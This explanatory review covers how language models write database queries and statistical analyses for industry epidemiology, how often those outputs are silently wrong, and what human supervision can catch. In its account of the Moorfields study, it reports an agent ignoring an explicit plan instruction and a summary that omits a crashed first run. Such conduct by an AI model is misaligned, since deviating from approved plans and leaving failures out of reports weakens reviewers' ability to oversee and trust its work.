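# Human oversight of epidemiological analyses written by language models in industry

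## What do language models write for epidemiologists, and what does supervision mean?

Epidemiology is the study of how often diseases and other health events occur in populations, and of what makes them more or less common. Much of it reuses existing data, which in industry come largely from hospital computers and insurers' payment systems. To find out how many people with a given disease start a given drug each year, an analyst writes database code, runs it over the records of perhaps millions of patients, and reports a number. Companies, hospitals and universities now also have large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write that code. This saves skilled labour, but a faulty line of code can return an ordinary-looking number, and the people who build these systems usually say that a human should supervise them. The supervisor's checks would depend on what the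 data are and how a question becomes a number.

### Health records, claims and codes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, issued guidance to companies on real-world data, which is information about patients' health and care collected in routine practice rather than for a research study. The guidance, *Real-World Data* (2024), covers two sources. Electronic health records contain what clinicians enter while they treat people, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory values and notes. Claims are the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. Both sources are incomplete. The FDA points out that claims can miss cheap generic drugs and free samples, while a hospital's records can miss the care that a patient gets elsewhere. One person who attends several hospitals may also appear in pooled data as several people.

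Both kinds of database store diagnoses and drugs mainly as codes from many coding systems. Blacketer, in *The Common Data Model*, gives the example of the code 011, which means tuberculosis of the lungs in one version of the international disease classification, inpatient care in one American hospital billing list, and tumours of the nervous system in another. OMOP (the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership model) is a common layout and vocabulary that removes this ambiguity. Every OMOP database has the same tables with the same column names, and codes from different systems that mean the same thing map to one standard concept with its own number. An analyst can therefore write a query once and run it on many databases. According to *FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026), the networks that use OMOP cover nearly a billion patients in 83 countries. Converting records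 to OMOP loses some detail, however, because common layouts rarely carry over everything in the original records.

A code list is the set of codes that defines a disease, drug or procedure in a database. These lists are usually long. For a heart attack, Kostka, in *Defining Cohorts*, takes the concept "myocardial infarction" and everything beneath it in the hierarchy, then removes "old myocardial infarction", which would include people whose heart attack was in the past. That leaves nearly a hundred standard concepts, representing hundreds of codes in the source databases. Her list for ACE inhibitors, a family of blood-pressure drugs, contains 21,536 concepts.

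A cohort is the group of patients who meet a study's entry rules. Kostka argues that defining one takes more than a code list, because somebody must also decide whether to count only the first occurrence of a code or any occurrence, when a patient enters (the index date), and when the patient leaves.

Many of the questions then concern one of two measures, prevalence or incidence. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* defines prevalence as the proportion of a population that has a condition at a given time, counting every current case, whether it was diagnosed yesterday or 20 years ago. Incidence counts only new cases. Calculating it requires specifying the number of new cases, the population at risk and the time period, according to *Incidence*, a EUPATI training page for patients. Expressed as a proportion, incidence is the share of people free of the condition at the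 start who develop it during the period.

### Why companies ask

A company planning a clinical trial wants to know how many patients would meet its entry rules. One considering a new product wants to know how many people do badly on existing treatment, which the industry calls unmet need. *Retrieval augmented text-to-SQL generation for epidemiological question answering using electronic health records* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2024) lists both uses and presents a query writer that the drug company Bayer was trying out. After a drug is approved, companies also ask about safety, such as whether people who take it end up in hospital more often than people who take a competitor. Some of the answers go to regulators. Under a 2016 US law, the FDA has a programme to consider such evidence for new uses of drugs already on the market. It asks companies to submit the analysis plan, which fixes the cohort,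 variables, models and outputs, before they conduct the study. Insurers and national health services want similar figures before they agree to pay for a drug. The same kind of query may therefore feed a rough count that somebody will redo next month or a decision about who gets a medicine.

Such work normally takes several people. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, describe it as a close collaboration among clinicians, health informatics engineers and data scientists. Moeller-Grell and colleagues call the necessary mix of clinical, epidemiological and technical skill rare. This scarcity explains the appeal of a system that takes a question in plain English, but it also makes oversight difficult because the people best able to check the output are in short supply.

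### From question to number

Answering the question "What share of people who start drug X go into hospital within a year?" first requires definitions of "start" and "hospital", which may or may not include a night in the emergency department. The next step is to find the matching codes. In the system that Moeller-Grell and colleagues built, one component looks up medical terms in the OMOP vocabulary and, when a term is ambiguous, passes on ranked candidates with confidence scores. "Diabetic" may become type 2 diabetes, and "last year" may become a pair of dates. These are decisions about what the question means, and a human analyst might have checked them with the person who asked it.

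The model then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for selecting, joining and counting records in a database. This step is called text-to-SQL. The database runs the query and returns a table. If the question requires more than a count, for example a comparison of two drugs that adjusts for age and earlier illness, the model also writes a script in a statistical language such as R to fit a regression to the extracted data. Finally, it writes a paragraph describing the result.

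Errors can occur at any step on this path. In *ProCARE*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) observed models that matched a study concept to a missing or unsuitable data field, code that departed from its own specification (for instance, in the order of events), and reports that turned a descriptive statistic into a clinical claim the analysis could not support.

Systems differ in how much of an analysis they carry out. A one-shot query writer turns a question into a single query. An agent starts from a goal, plans the analysis, writes and runs code, reads the output and revises, for as many rounds as its limits allow. *CohortFlow* (2026) lists examples of both, including Criteria2Query, a 2019 system that translates trial entry rules into database queries, and EHRAgent, which runs code repeatedly over health records. When Li and colleagues gave agents the protocols of published studies and a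 hospital database, the agents averaged between 24 and 80 steps per study, depending on the model and the software around it. In *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2026), Bann, Lowther and colleagues gave an agent two research questions with simulated data, and it produced analysis plans, code, results from running the code, and charts.

A reviewer has one query to read from a one-shot writer, but a plan, scripts and a log of intermediate steps from an agent, whose later steps depend on its early choices. Revision does not necessarily help with the worst mistakes. The one-shot writer at Bayer makes up to three attempts to repair a query, but only if the query fails to execute. A query that runs and returns the wrong number triggers no repair. A mistake like this, which gives no warning and produces a plausible result, is called a silent error.

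### One question, three answers

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that 10,000 people in a claims database start drug X in 2024, and that 300 of them go into hospital at least once in the following year. The right answer is 3.0%. In an OMOP database the query might look like this:

```sql
WITH users AS (
  SELECT person_id, MIN(drug_exposure_start_date) AS start_date
  FROM drug_exposure
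  WHERE drug_concept_id IN (SELECT concept_id FROM drug_x_codes)
    AND drug_exposure_start_date BETWEEN '2024-01-01' AND '2024-12-31'
  GROUP BY person_id
), new_users AS (
  SELECT * FROM users u
  WHERE NOT EXISTS (                                 -- (A) no earlier use
    SELECT 1 FROM drug_exposure d
    WHERE d.person_id = u.person_id
      AND d.drug_concept_id IN (SELECT concept_id FROM drug_x_codes)
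      AND d.drug_exposure_start_date >= u.start_date - 365
      AND d.drug_exposure_start_date <  u.start_date)
)
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT n.person_id) AS patients,
       COUNT(DISTINCT v.person_id) AS in_hospital    -- (B) people, not stays
FROM new_users n
LEFT JOIN visit_occurrence v
  ON  v.person_id = n.person_id
  AND v.visit_concept_id = 9201                      -- inpatient stay
  AND v.visit_start_date BETWEEN n.start_date + 1 AND n.start_date + 365;
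```

The first block finds everyone with a record of the drug in 2024 and takes each person's earliest date. The second keeps only those with no record of it in the 365 days before that date, the look-back the FDA uses in its example of how to define a new user. The last block counts these people and how many of them had at least one inpatient stay in the year after they started. A full version would also require each patient to have been in the database for the whole look-back year, as Kostka does in her own example. Without that requirement, someone who had changed insurers a month earlier would be counted as a new user even if they were already taking the drug.

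Now delete the word DISTINCT at the line marked B. The query counts stays. If 230 of the 300 patients went in once, 50 twice and 20 three times, there were 390 stays, and the answer becomes 3.9%. Or leave B alone and delete the condition at A. That lets in another 4,000 people who were already taking the drug before 2024, of whom 50 went into hospital, and the answer becomes 2.5%. (A lower risk among earlier users is quite possible in practice, since people who do badly on a drug tend to stop it.)

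| Query (all numbers invented) | Counted as in hospital | Patients | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 300 people | 10,000 | 3.0% |
| Without DISTINCT at B | 390 stays | 10,000 | 3.9% |
| Without the condition at A | 350 people | 14,000 | 2.5% |

All three versions run, and none of the three percentages looks odd. Each is a sound answer to some question. A hospital planner may well want to know that 10,000 new users account for 390 stays, and 2.5% is the one-year risk among everybody who used the drug in 2024, including people who had started it earlier. But the two wrong versions don't answer the question that was asked, and the database software cannot check for that. A safety team that compared 3.9% for drug X with a correct 3.0% for a competing drug would find a 30% excess that does not exist. With 2.5%, it would wrongly conclude that drug X's risk was a sixth lower.

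The confusion of people with events is much older than language models. The BMJ textbook *Epidemiology for the uninitiated* says that notifications of gonorrhoea in England and Wales rose dramatically during the 1960s, and that nobody knows how much of the rise came from more people catching it and how much from the same people catching it more often. The gap in the invented example is not unusually wide. The example has 1.3 stays per hospital patient, while the hospital database that Li and colleagues used has 431,231 admissions for 299,712 patients, or about 1.44 each. Fan and colleagues write that a valid analysis depends on details that observational data often leave implicit, including the choice between patients and events and the choice of index date.

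### Degrees of supervision

Published accounts use the word "supervision" loosely. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi wrote that use of their system at Bayer was "carefully monitored and supervised", and did not define either word. Bann and colleagues imagine a range of roles for AI, from narrow tasks under close human supervision to a fully autonomous research agent, and concluded from their own trial that code review "remains essential". In practice at least four arrangements are possible:

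- Somebody checks every output together with its code. The reviewer compares the query, the code list and any statistical script with the question or the analysis plan before anyone uses the number. Both faults in the example are there to be seen, one as a missing word and the other as a missing condition.
- Somebody checks every result, but not the code. The reviewer sees "3.9%", perhaps with a paragraph of summary, and judges it from experience. Nothing about 3.9% raises an alarm. A total of 14,000 patients might, if the reviewer happens to know roughly how many people started the drug that year.
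- Somebody checks a sample, say one answer in ten with its code. This can show how often the system errs, but the other nine answers go out unread.
- Nobody checks anything.

Supervised use means that a qualified person checks each output before anyone relies on it. Checking only the results counts as supervision, but it gives the reviewer much less information than reading the code. Unsupervised use means that people rely on an output before anyone has checked it. This includes every output left unchecked when reviewers check only a sample.

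It is also hard to say who is "qualified", because finding different faults takes different knowledge. An epidemiologist will know that a study of new users needs a look-back period, but may be slow to notice that a page of SQL lacks one, because many epidemiologists, as Bann and colleagues remark, specialise in a single statistical package or language. A database programmer will probably spot the missing DISTINCT, but could miss the absent look-back period if the request said only "users of drug X", because the faulty query matches that request. The third candidate is the colleague in marketing or trial planning who asked the question. That person cannot read code and so can check only the result, whatever the company's policy says.

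Some designers try to show such users more. A later system from Bayer splits a cohort into its entry rules and shows how many patients remain after each. Even so, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2025), in *Generating patient cohorts from electronic health records*, concede that the model remains largely a "black box" for people unfamiliar with SQL. In the example, a colleague who expected a line for "no earlier use" could notice that it was missing, but the display would not show that the final count was of stays rather than patients.

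## How often are the generated database queries wrong?

To count silent errors, researchers collect questions, have people write a correct query for each, and compare that query's result (the reference answer) with the result of the model's query. The execution rate is the share of generated queries that run without an error message. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's result matches the reference answer. Subtracting accuracy from the execution rate gives the share of questions that got a wrong answer with no warning.

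In early 2024, the best model in a test at Bayer gave a wrong answer of this kind to about a fifth of the questions. By 2026, newer models got roughly one in twenty routine questions wrong, but even good ones failed about one in six questions that contained a known epidemiological trap.

### The 2024 study at Bayer

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi collected typical questions from epidemiology specialists and paired them with hand-written queries. The 306 pairs include two rewordings of each question, but the tests used only one version of each, or about 102 questions. The questions were fairly demanding, and a typical reference query drew on two or three tables and applied six logical conditions.

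Where a query needs medical codes, the model writes a placeholder, such as one for the condition "dysphagia" (trouble swallowing). A second step finds the 50 terms closest to each placeholder in SNOMED, a large clinical vocabulary, and GPT-4 Turbo selects which to keep. The completed query then runs on a database, which in the tests held synthetic US Medicare claims for 6.8 million people.

An answer counted as correct if it came within 10% of the reference answer. The authors allowed this tolerance for variation in the coding step because they wanted to test the logic of the queries. In the invented example of drug X, where the right answer was 3.0%, both faulty queries would have failed, but an answer of 2.8% would have passed.

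Solved examples helped most. For each new question the system searches the collection for similar questions and copies them, with their correct queries, into the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The authors removed the question under test from the search, so that the model could not simply copy the answer. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the six models in the comparison:

| What the prompt contained | Ran | Right | Ran but wrong |
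|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 77.5% | 28.4% | 49.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 91.2% | 38.2% | 53.0% |
| One random solved example | 97.1% | 50.0% | 47.1% |
| The most similar solved example | 97.1% | 72.5% | 24.6% |
| The two most similar solved examples | 98.0% | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| The correct query itself | 95.0% | 82.8% | 12.2% |

Detailed instructions made many more queries run, but they also raised the share of silent errors from 49% to 53%. With two solved examples, 98% of the queries ran, but a fifth of all questions still got a wrong answer. Someone checking only for error messages would have noticed only the 2% of queries that failed to run.

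In the last row, GPT-4 Turbo was given the correct query and still got about one question in six wrong, because it often altered the query. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo copied the query more faithfully and scored 91.1%.

The authors concluded that language models were "not yet sufficiently accurate for unsupervised use". At the time, Bayer was running the system in experimental mode, under supervision. The results support that caution, although with about 102 questions, chance alone could move the 77.5% by eight percentage points in either direction.

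### Does repairing failed queries help?

Other tests have found the same gap, and in one of them automatic repair did not close it. *BiomedSQL* (Koretsky, Willey and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a database of genes, diseases and drugs. The database holds research findings rather than patient records, but its questions also depend on unstated professional conventions, such as how strong a genetic association must be before it counts. The best system, an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini, matched the reference answer on 62.6% of questions, while only 2.6% of its queries failed to run. When the agent was allowed to review its query and result and try again, up to twice, every query ran, but accuracy was 61.7%. Two expert analysts who answered a sample of the questions scored 90%.

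The gap is wider for small models that a company can run on its own machines. *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Bhetwal, Bastakoti and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on a laptop with 60 questions about a synthetic database of drug production. Queries from the two best models passed the automatic checks 88% and 93% of the time. The paper also scored each query by dividing the number of rows it had in common with the reference answer by the number of rows that appeared in either, so a perfect match scores 1. The two models averaged 0.34 and 0.30.

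### Cohorts, hospital records and safety reports

A query that builds a cohort returns a set of people, so it can be partly right. In 2025 Ziletti and D'Ambrosi used real US insurance claims to compare the cohorts from their second system with reference cohorts, person by person. Precision is the share of people in the generated cohort who are eligible for it. Recall is the share of all eligible people whom the query found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. If 10,000 patients are eligible for a study and the query returns 9,000 people, 7,200 of whom are eligible, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.72 and F1 is 0.76.

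The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 of 0.75, close to that example, in which the cohort contains 1,800 people who don't belong and lacks 2,800 who do. Yet 99% of its queries were valid SQL. The average counts about 9% of the cohorts as zero because their queries failed or returned nobody. The rest averaged roughly 0.83, and a reviewer would have no immediate reason to doubt them. The authors acknowledge that the system gave no estimate of its own uncertainty to show where human review mattered most.

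Moeller-Grell and colleagues tested FastOMOP, their system of cooperating agents, on 2,047 questions. Accuracy was 0.84 on records from a US hospital, 0.865 on records from an NHS trust in Lancashire and 0.94 on synthetic data. They call this a reliability score, but in the form they used it covers only answerable questions and carries no penalty for wrong answers. Accuracy fell to about 0.4 when a question involved three or more medical concepts. In different parts of the paper, they suggest two explanations, which may both be true. One is that repeated look-ups and corrections exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once, and the other is that the component that finds codes relied on matching strings of letters.

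Even a simple count, such as the number of people with type 2 diabetes who started drug X and had no earlier heart failure, involves three concepts. FastOMOP also has rules that block forbidden operations, such as deleting a table, but a permitted query can still answer the wrong question.

Drug companies also keep databases of suspected side effects reported by doctors and patients. Monitoring these reports is called pharmacovigilance. GSK's database has more than 500 tables. *Automating Pharmacovigilance Evidence Generation* (Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 60 questions from GSK's user logs. When the model had only a 290-page description of the tables, 5 of its 60 queries passed (8.3%). When it also had a plain-language guide by the company's safety data experts, 47 passed (78.3%), including 6 of the 12 most complex.

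The guide supplied facts that no description of tables contains. For example, the database has no field for follow-up letters, and staff store them as attachments with "FU Attempt" in the classification, which a model could not guess. The 78.3% is hard to compare with the other figures because the paper defines a pass as a query that could run without modification, which makes the figure closer to an execution rate than to accuracy. A safety data expert judged each query, but the paper does not report how many of the 47 returned the right number.

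### What newer models have changed

The 77.5% figure from 2024 is out of date. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on 109 questions from a refined and extended version of the 2024 collection. Across all models and settings, 95.6% of the answers were correct, and Gemini 3 Pro answered every question correctly in three of its four settings. Solved examples had doubled GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy, but they raised the newer models' combined accuracy only from 94.7% to 96.9%. The comparison with 2024 is inexact because the newer test used real claims and a language model marked the answers, but the marking alone is very unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

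At that rate, a department that asks 50 routine questions a week would still receive about two wrong answers. The rate applies only to routine questions. Seven months later, Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026) presented a harder test in *ASCENT*. They searched the literature for recognised errors in epidemiology and wrote a question around each, without mentioning the error. One question is about the yearly incidence of gout. A naive query counts everyone with a gout diagnosis that year, including people who have had gout for a decade. A response passes if its reasoning avoids the error, whatever method it uses.

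The authors ran 156 such questions on American health records in their original layout and 153 on an OMOP version. A fixed sequence wrote a query, filled in the codes, ran it and reported the result, revising only queries that failed to run. It passed 50% of the questions on the original layout and 49% on OMOP. Its queries were written by newer models than those that had scored 95.6% in February, so the drop must come mainly from the questions. Agents could also inspect the data, run checks and rewrite their queries. The best configurations, both with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, passed 83% and 84%. With the freely available gpt-oss-120b, FastOMOP's default model, agents passed between 38% and 61% and on average did barely better than the fixed sequence.

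Even 84% is an upper bound, because each question checks for only one designated error, and a response that avoids it can be wrong in some other way.

These tests date from the summer of 2026, and models released since may do better. The 62.6% on BiomedSQL and the 0.75 for cohorts come from models of early 2025 or before, and GSK's 78.3% comes from GPT-4, so all three probably understate what is possible now, by an unknown amount. Newer models may improve less on FastOMOP's 0.4, which was partly due to how the software looked up codes. But *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), which appeared in November and uses 2,241 tables from Statistics Netherlands, reports that current models still have difficulty writing correct SQL for statistical questions.

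### Kinds of error

Bayer's staff have used ASCENT on real projects, with 36 users making about 13,000 calls to it between July and September 2026. According to Ziletti and colleagues, the queries with mistakes that mattered all ran and returned plausible numbers. Their account and the tests suggest five main kinds of mistake.

**Codes.** When software expands a code list automatically, the list can include codes that fall outside the disease in question. It can also look complete but lack codes that the database uses. Questions about drugs seem harder than questions about diseases. In the Lancashire records, Moeller-Grell and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.94 for questions about a single condition and 0.50 for questions about a single drug. The single-drug questions need almost no logic ("How many patients are taking dalteparin?"), so the errors probably come from the codes, although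 there were only 30 drug questions.

**Joins.** A join links the rows of one table to the rows of another, and Koretsky and colleagues found that queries with joins were among the hardest for models. In the drug X query, using an ordinary join instead of the LEFT JOIN would drop every patient who never went into hospital. Only the 300 hospitalised patients would remain, giving an obviously wrong answer of 100%. Other errors are easy to miss. If a patient has two prescriptions and three hospital stays, joining the two tables on the patient's number alone produces six rows. Each stay appears twice, so any total counts its cost twice.

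**Time windows.** A correct query for the gout question needs a look-back period. FastOMOP scored well on questions about time, with 0.90 on the US hospital's records and 0.97 on the Lancashire records. But those questions state the timing, for example "more than 30 days after", whereas colleagues who ask about incidence rarely say how long a look-back they want.

**Denominators.** Another of Bayer's trap questions asks for the cervical cancer screening rate among adult women. The denominator should exclude women who have had the cervix removed, because they are not eligible for routine screening, but the question doesn't mention them. A similar problem arises when a field is mostly empty, because an average of its values describes only the patients who have one.

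Users of ASCENT found queries that counted some hospitalisations more than once because they counted individual billing records. How much this inflates a number depends on the data. Fan and colleagues' liver cancer records contain 12,847 visits by 1,295 patients, so counting visits instead of patients would give a number about ten times too high, and somebody would probably notice. A number that is 30% too high, as in the drug X example, is much easier to believe.

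Mixed units of measurement can also cause errors. Bayer's test includes a question about patients with blood glucose above 250 mg/dL, and the database records glucose in more than one unit. A reading of 15 mmol/L is about 270 mg/dL and should count, but a query that compares the raw number with 250 leaves it out.

Published counts by type of error are rare, and the one available here does not use these categories. *Reliable Curation of EHR Dataset via Large Language Models under Environmental Constraints* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 707 questions about hospital records, and the model answered 81% correctly. Of the failures, 35% were syntax errors, which the database software reports. Another 10% came from values that did not match the database exactly, such as "M" for "m", which often produced an empty table. Most failures of these two types would be easy to notice.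 A further 27% of the failures concerned rankings, where the model was arguably not wrong.

### Why scores run high or low

The ranking questions asked for lists such as the five most common drugs. If two drugs tie for fifth place, the reference query returns six drugs and the model's query returns five. Both answers are reasonable, but only the list of six was marked correct. If Xiong and colleagues had accepted both, accuracy would have risen from 81% to about 86%.

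Ambiguity can change a score much more. For example, "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" may refer to age now or age at diagnosis. In their February 2026 study, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi also gave the models several explicit readings of each question and required an answer that fitted each one. Accuracy across the five models was 74.4%, compared with 95.6% when the models only had to give one answer to the original wording. They explain that the single reference answer usually matches the reading a model would choose anyway. The lower figure includes some unnatural readings, but it is still a reason for caution when a user intends a less common reading.

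Reference answers can also be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found widespread errors in two general tests, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow. Neither test concerns health records, but people write reference queries for health databases in much the same way and can make the same mistakes. A faulty reference answer lowers the score of a model that is right and raises the score of a model that makes the same mistake. Inflated scores are a risk wherever a model drafts the reference queries, as happened for Bayer's 2025 cohorts, although people then reviewed and corrected those drafts. On BiomedSQL, where a question can have several valid queries, the experts' score of 90% suggests that even an excellent system might not reach 100%.

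Templates make a test look larger than it is. BiomedSQL's 68,000 questions come from 40 originals, with different genes, diseases and drugs substituted. FastOMOP's 2,047 questions come from 56 templates, and its developers adjusted their prompts using one question from each template before the test, so the test contained no new types of question. The developers also kept only questions whose answer was not zero. Zero may well be the correct answer to a trial planner's question, but a query with the wrong codes also returns zero.

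Synthetic data also tend to inflate a system's scores because they lack much of the disorder of real records. FastOMOP's synthetic dataset had only 27 patients, so two quite different queries could easily return the same count, and a wrong query could be marked correct. Accuracy on the same single-drug questions was 0.95 on this dataset and 0.50 in Lancashire.

Ziletti and colleagues had two language models independently grade every response to the trap questions, and a third settle their disagreements. The two graders disagreed on 18% of responses for the original records and 13% for the OMOP version. The best agents failed about the same share of questions, so a difference of two or three points between systems on this test means little.

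## How often are the generated statistics wrong?

When a question needs more than a count, the agent must also choose a statistical method, decide which variables to include in the analysis and interpret the result. A wrong choice can be as hard to notice as a wrong query.

In the most detailed study so far, an agent completed 17 of 18 analyses of a hospital dataset, but its main estimate was 7% to 15% too low in five of them. When agents had to rebuild whole published studies from raw records, the best agent succeeded on about 40%. In a test of patient selection alone, success rates ranged from zero to over 90%, depending largely on the software and the guidance it gave the agent about the database. These figures count only departures from a plan or a published analysis, not mistakes in the plan itself.

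### The Moorfields study

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent redo a published study from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The study followed 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision and that doctors treat with repeated eye injections. The original researchers had released their data and script, so Wu, Fu and colleagues could check each result against a reference answer.

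The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three versions. Chat works by conversation, Code writes and runs scripts on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom and can pick its own programming language. Each version worked at three levels of instruction:

- With only the data, it had to propose research questions.
- With definitions of three outcomes, it had to write an analysis plan and carry it out.
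- With a finished plan, it had only to carry it out.

Running each combination three times gave 27 runs, 18 of which were meant to produce statistics. The other nine produced 18 research questions, which two graders rated 4.2 out of 5 for importance but only 3.0 for novelty. A few of the questions needed data that the dataset did not contain.

The outcomes were the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart, how long it stayed at that level, and the time until it fell to 35 letters or fewer. Many patients stop attending before any of this happens, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate allows for them. Each time an eye reaches the outcome, the method calculates the share of eyes still under observation that did not, and it multiplies these shares together over time. The median is the time at which the product falls to one half. The agent did this part well, as its median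 time to 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run and the other two medians were just as stable.

It did less well with hazard ratios, which come from a Cox model. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups reach an outcome, among those who have not reached it yet. In the reference analysis, the hazard ratio for starting with five more letters of vision was 1.434, so those eyes reached the 70-letter mark at a 43% higher rate.

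| Run | Eyes analysed | Hazard ratio per five letters |
|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Own plan, Chat 1 | 5,794 | crashed, then ran again |
| Own plan, Chat 2 and 3, Code 1 to 3 | 5,794 | 1.44 (reported as 1.075 per letter) |
| Own plan, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 |
| Own plan, Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 |
| Own plan, Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 |
| Finished plan, Chat 1 to 3 | 5,978 | 1.260, 1.219, about 1.43 |
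| Finished plan, Code 1 to 3 | 5,978 | 1.264, 1.436, about 1.43 |
| Finished plan, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.433 |
| Finished plan, Cowork 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 |
| Finished plan, Cowork 3 | none | failed completely |

### The errors one by one

Seven of the nine runs that wrote their own plan lost the same 184 eyes. Their code used a strict inequality, such as "less than", where the reference script used one like "less than or equal to", so eyes exactly on the limit dropped out. That was 3% of the cohort, and it did little harm here, since the medians and hazard ratios hardly moved. It would do more harm in data where many patients sit exactly on a limit, as happens when clinicians round their measurements. With a finished plan that spelled out the limits, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes. (The paper's text says all eight, but its table gives 5,809 for one of them.)

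The finished plan also contained an instruction, with an explanation, to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model. According to Wu and colleagues, every completed run included it anyway. One reason to leave it out is that an eye taking four years to reach 70 letters has time for many more injections than one taking four months, so the count partly reflects the outcome. The hazard ratio was between 1.219 and 1.264 in four of the eight runs and stayed near 1.43 in the other four, for reasons that are unclear. Wu and colleagues are also not entirely consistent about the fault, because they write in a table note that the agent failed to treat the count as something that changes over time.

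The gap between hazard ratios of 1.434 and 1.219 widens over larger differences in starting vision, because hazard ratios multiply. For an eye that starts 20 letters better, the estimated rate is 4.2 times as high under the reference model and 2.2 times as high under the lowest estimate.

Five runs reported the hazard ratio per letter (1.075) instead of the usual ratio per five letters (1.44). The two are equivalent, since 1.075 to the fifth power is 1.44, but a clinician who expected the usual units would mistake 1.075 for a very weak effect.

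One script crashed because it treated vision as a set of categories, although the agent's plan had called for a continuous scale. The agent corrected the script and ran it again. The agent's summary gave the results of the second run and did not mention the first.

The strangest results came from a Cowork run that switched from R to Python. To let variables change over time, an analyst can split each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row of data for each. The reference analysis had 35,949 rows, and this run had 83,088. The extra rows inflated the concordance, which is the share of pairs of eyes in which the model assigned the higher rate to the eye that reached the outcome first. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The reference model scored 0.749 and this run scored 0.867, which a reviewer could easily mistake for an improvement.

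The same run reversed an effect, reporting that eyes with better vision at the start were "paradoxically associated with shorter duration" of good vision, with a confident explanation. Wu and colleagues consider such an error undetectable without expert review of the code. That seems too strong, because an eye doctor would probably question the reversed association. The inflated concordance has no similar sign of error.

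In another run's results, the drug aflibercept was better at getting eyes to 70 letters, whereas the original study found no difference between drugs on that outcome. The run's hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.427, almost exactly right, so a reviewer who checked only that number would have passed the analysis.

### Good plans and good prose

In all nine plans, the agent chose suitable methods and proposed ways to deal with immortal time bias, which arises when patients must survive, or stay well, for some time before they can be counted in a group. But the quality of a plan did not predict the quality of the code. One of the two best plans led to the crash and the other to the hazard ratio of 1.329, even though both excluded the injection count. The vaguest plan led to the right cohort and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine runs are too few to show that planning and coding skill are unrelated,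 but they show that an approved plan does not guarantee correct code.

A satisfactory written summary does not guarantee a sound analysis either. The agent copied numbers from its logs accurately in nearly every run. A clinician judged 8 of the 17 summaries fully satisfactory and found minor problems in 7 and serious ones in 2 (the reversed effect and the claim about aflibercept). Yet seven of the eight satisfactory summaries came from runs that had either lost the 184 eyes or included the injection count. Their main hazard ratios happened to be right, so these summaries were not misleading on that point, but readers could not tell from the text whether an analysis was sound or had reached the right result by luck.

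The study is limited to one dataset, which people had already cleaned, and one model, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones. The 18 runs were not independent, because runs of the same version often made exactly the same mistakes. The model could also recall some of the published results when asked, including the cohort of 5,978 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43. This may have helped it choose methods, but it still reported 5,794 eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.329.

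Bann and colleagues saw similar errors at an earlier stage, when their agent was cleaning simulated data. With GPT-4.1, it removed everyone shorter than 1.2 metres when the limit should have been 1 metre. With both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, it guessed which numbers in the sex column meant male and female. A wrong guess would swap every finding about men and women without changing any of the numbers. The test covered only two questions and models from 2025, so it doesn't establish how often such errors happen.

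*Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of study planning. It used 46 protocols of drug studies from European and American registers. Models received little more than each study's title and were asked for its design, index date, entry rules, follow-up and other details. GPT-4o did fairly well. On one group of protocols, its median score for agreement with the real protocol was 4 out of 5 on eight of the nine questions. Two small models trained on medical text did much worse.

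Medical codes were the weak point. Of the 477 sets of codes that the models proposed, 113 matched the protocol. Most of the sets that didn't match left out codes the experts had used. Another sixth used a different coding system, which is often a difference of convention rather than a mistake. The models are old and lacked the code look-up that the systems in the previous section have. The study still suggests that a plan can read well but omit many of the codes needed to define the cohort.

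The 46-protocol study also shows how unsettled this research is. In their April preprint, Zhang and colleagues concluded that prompt style strongly influenced performance. In the September journal version, they reported no significant difference between the two styles when the model was the same (p = 0.93).

### Whole studies

The Moorfields data came in one clean file. In practice an agent also has to find the patients in a large database, and several tests in 2026 covered all or part of that longer task.

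Li and colleagues, whose hospital database was mentioned earlier, gave agents the methods of 162 published studies and asked them to reproduce each study from the raw records. A run succeeded only if the agent answered every multiple-choice question about the findings correctly and every effect matched the published one in direction and statistical significance. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, finished 99.4% of the tasks and succeeded on 39.9%. It matched 60.3% of the individual effects, but its overall success rate was lower because a typical study has several items and a run fails if any of them is wrong.

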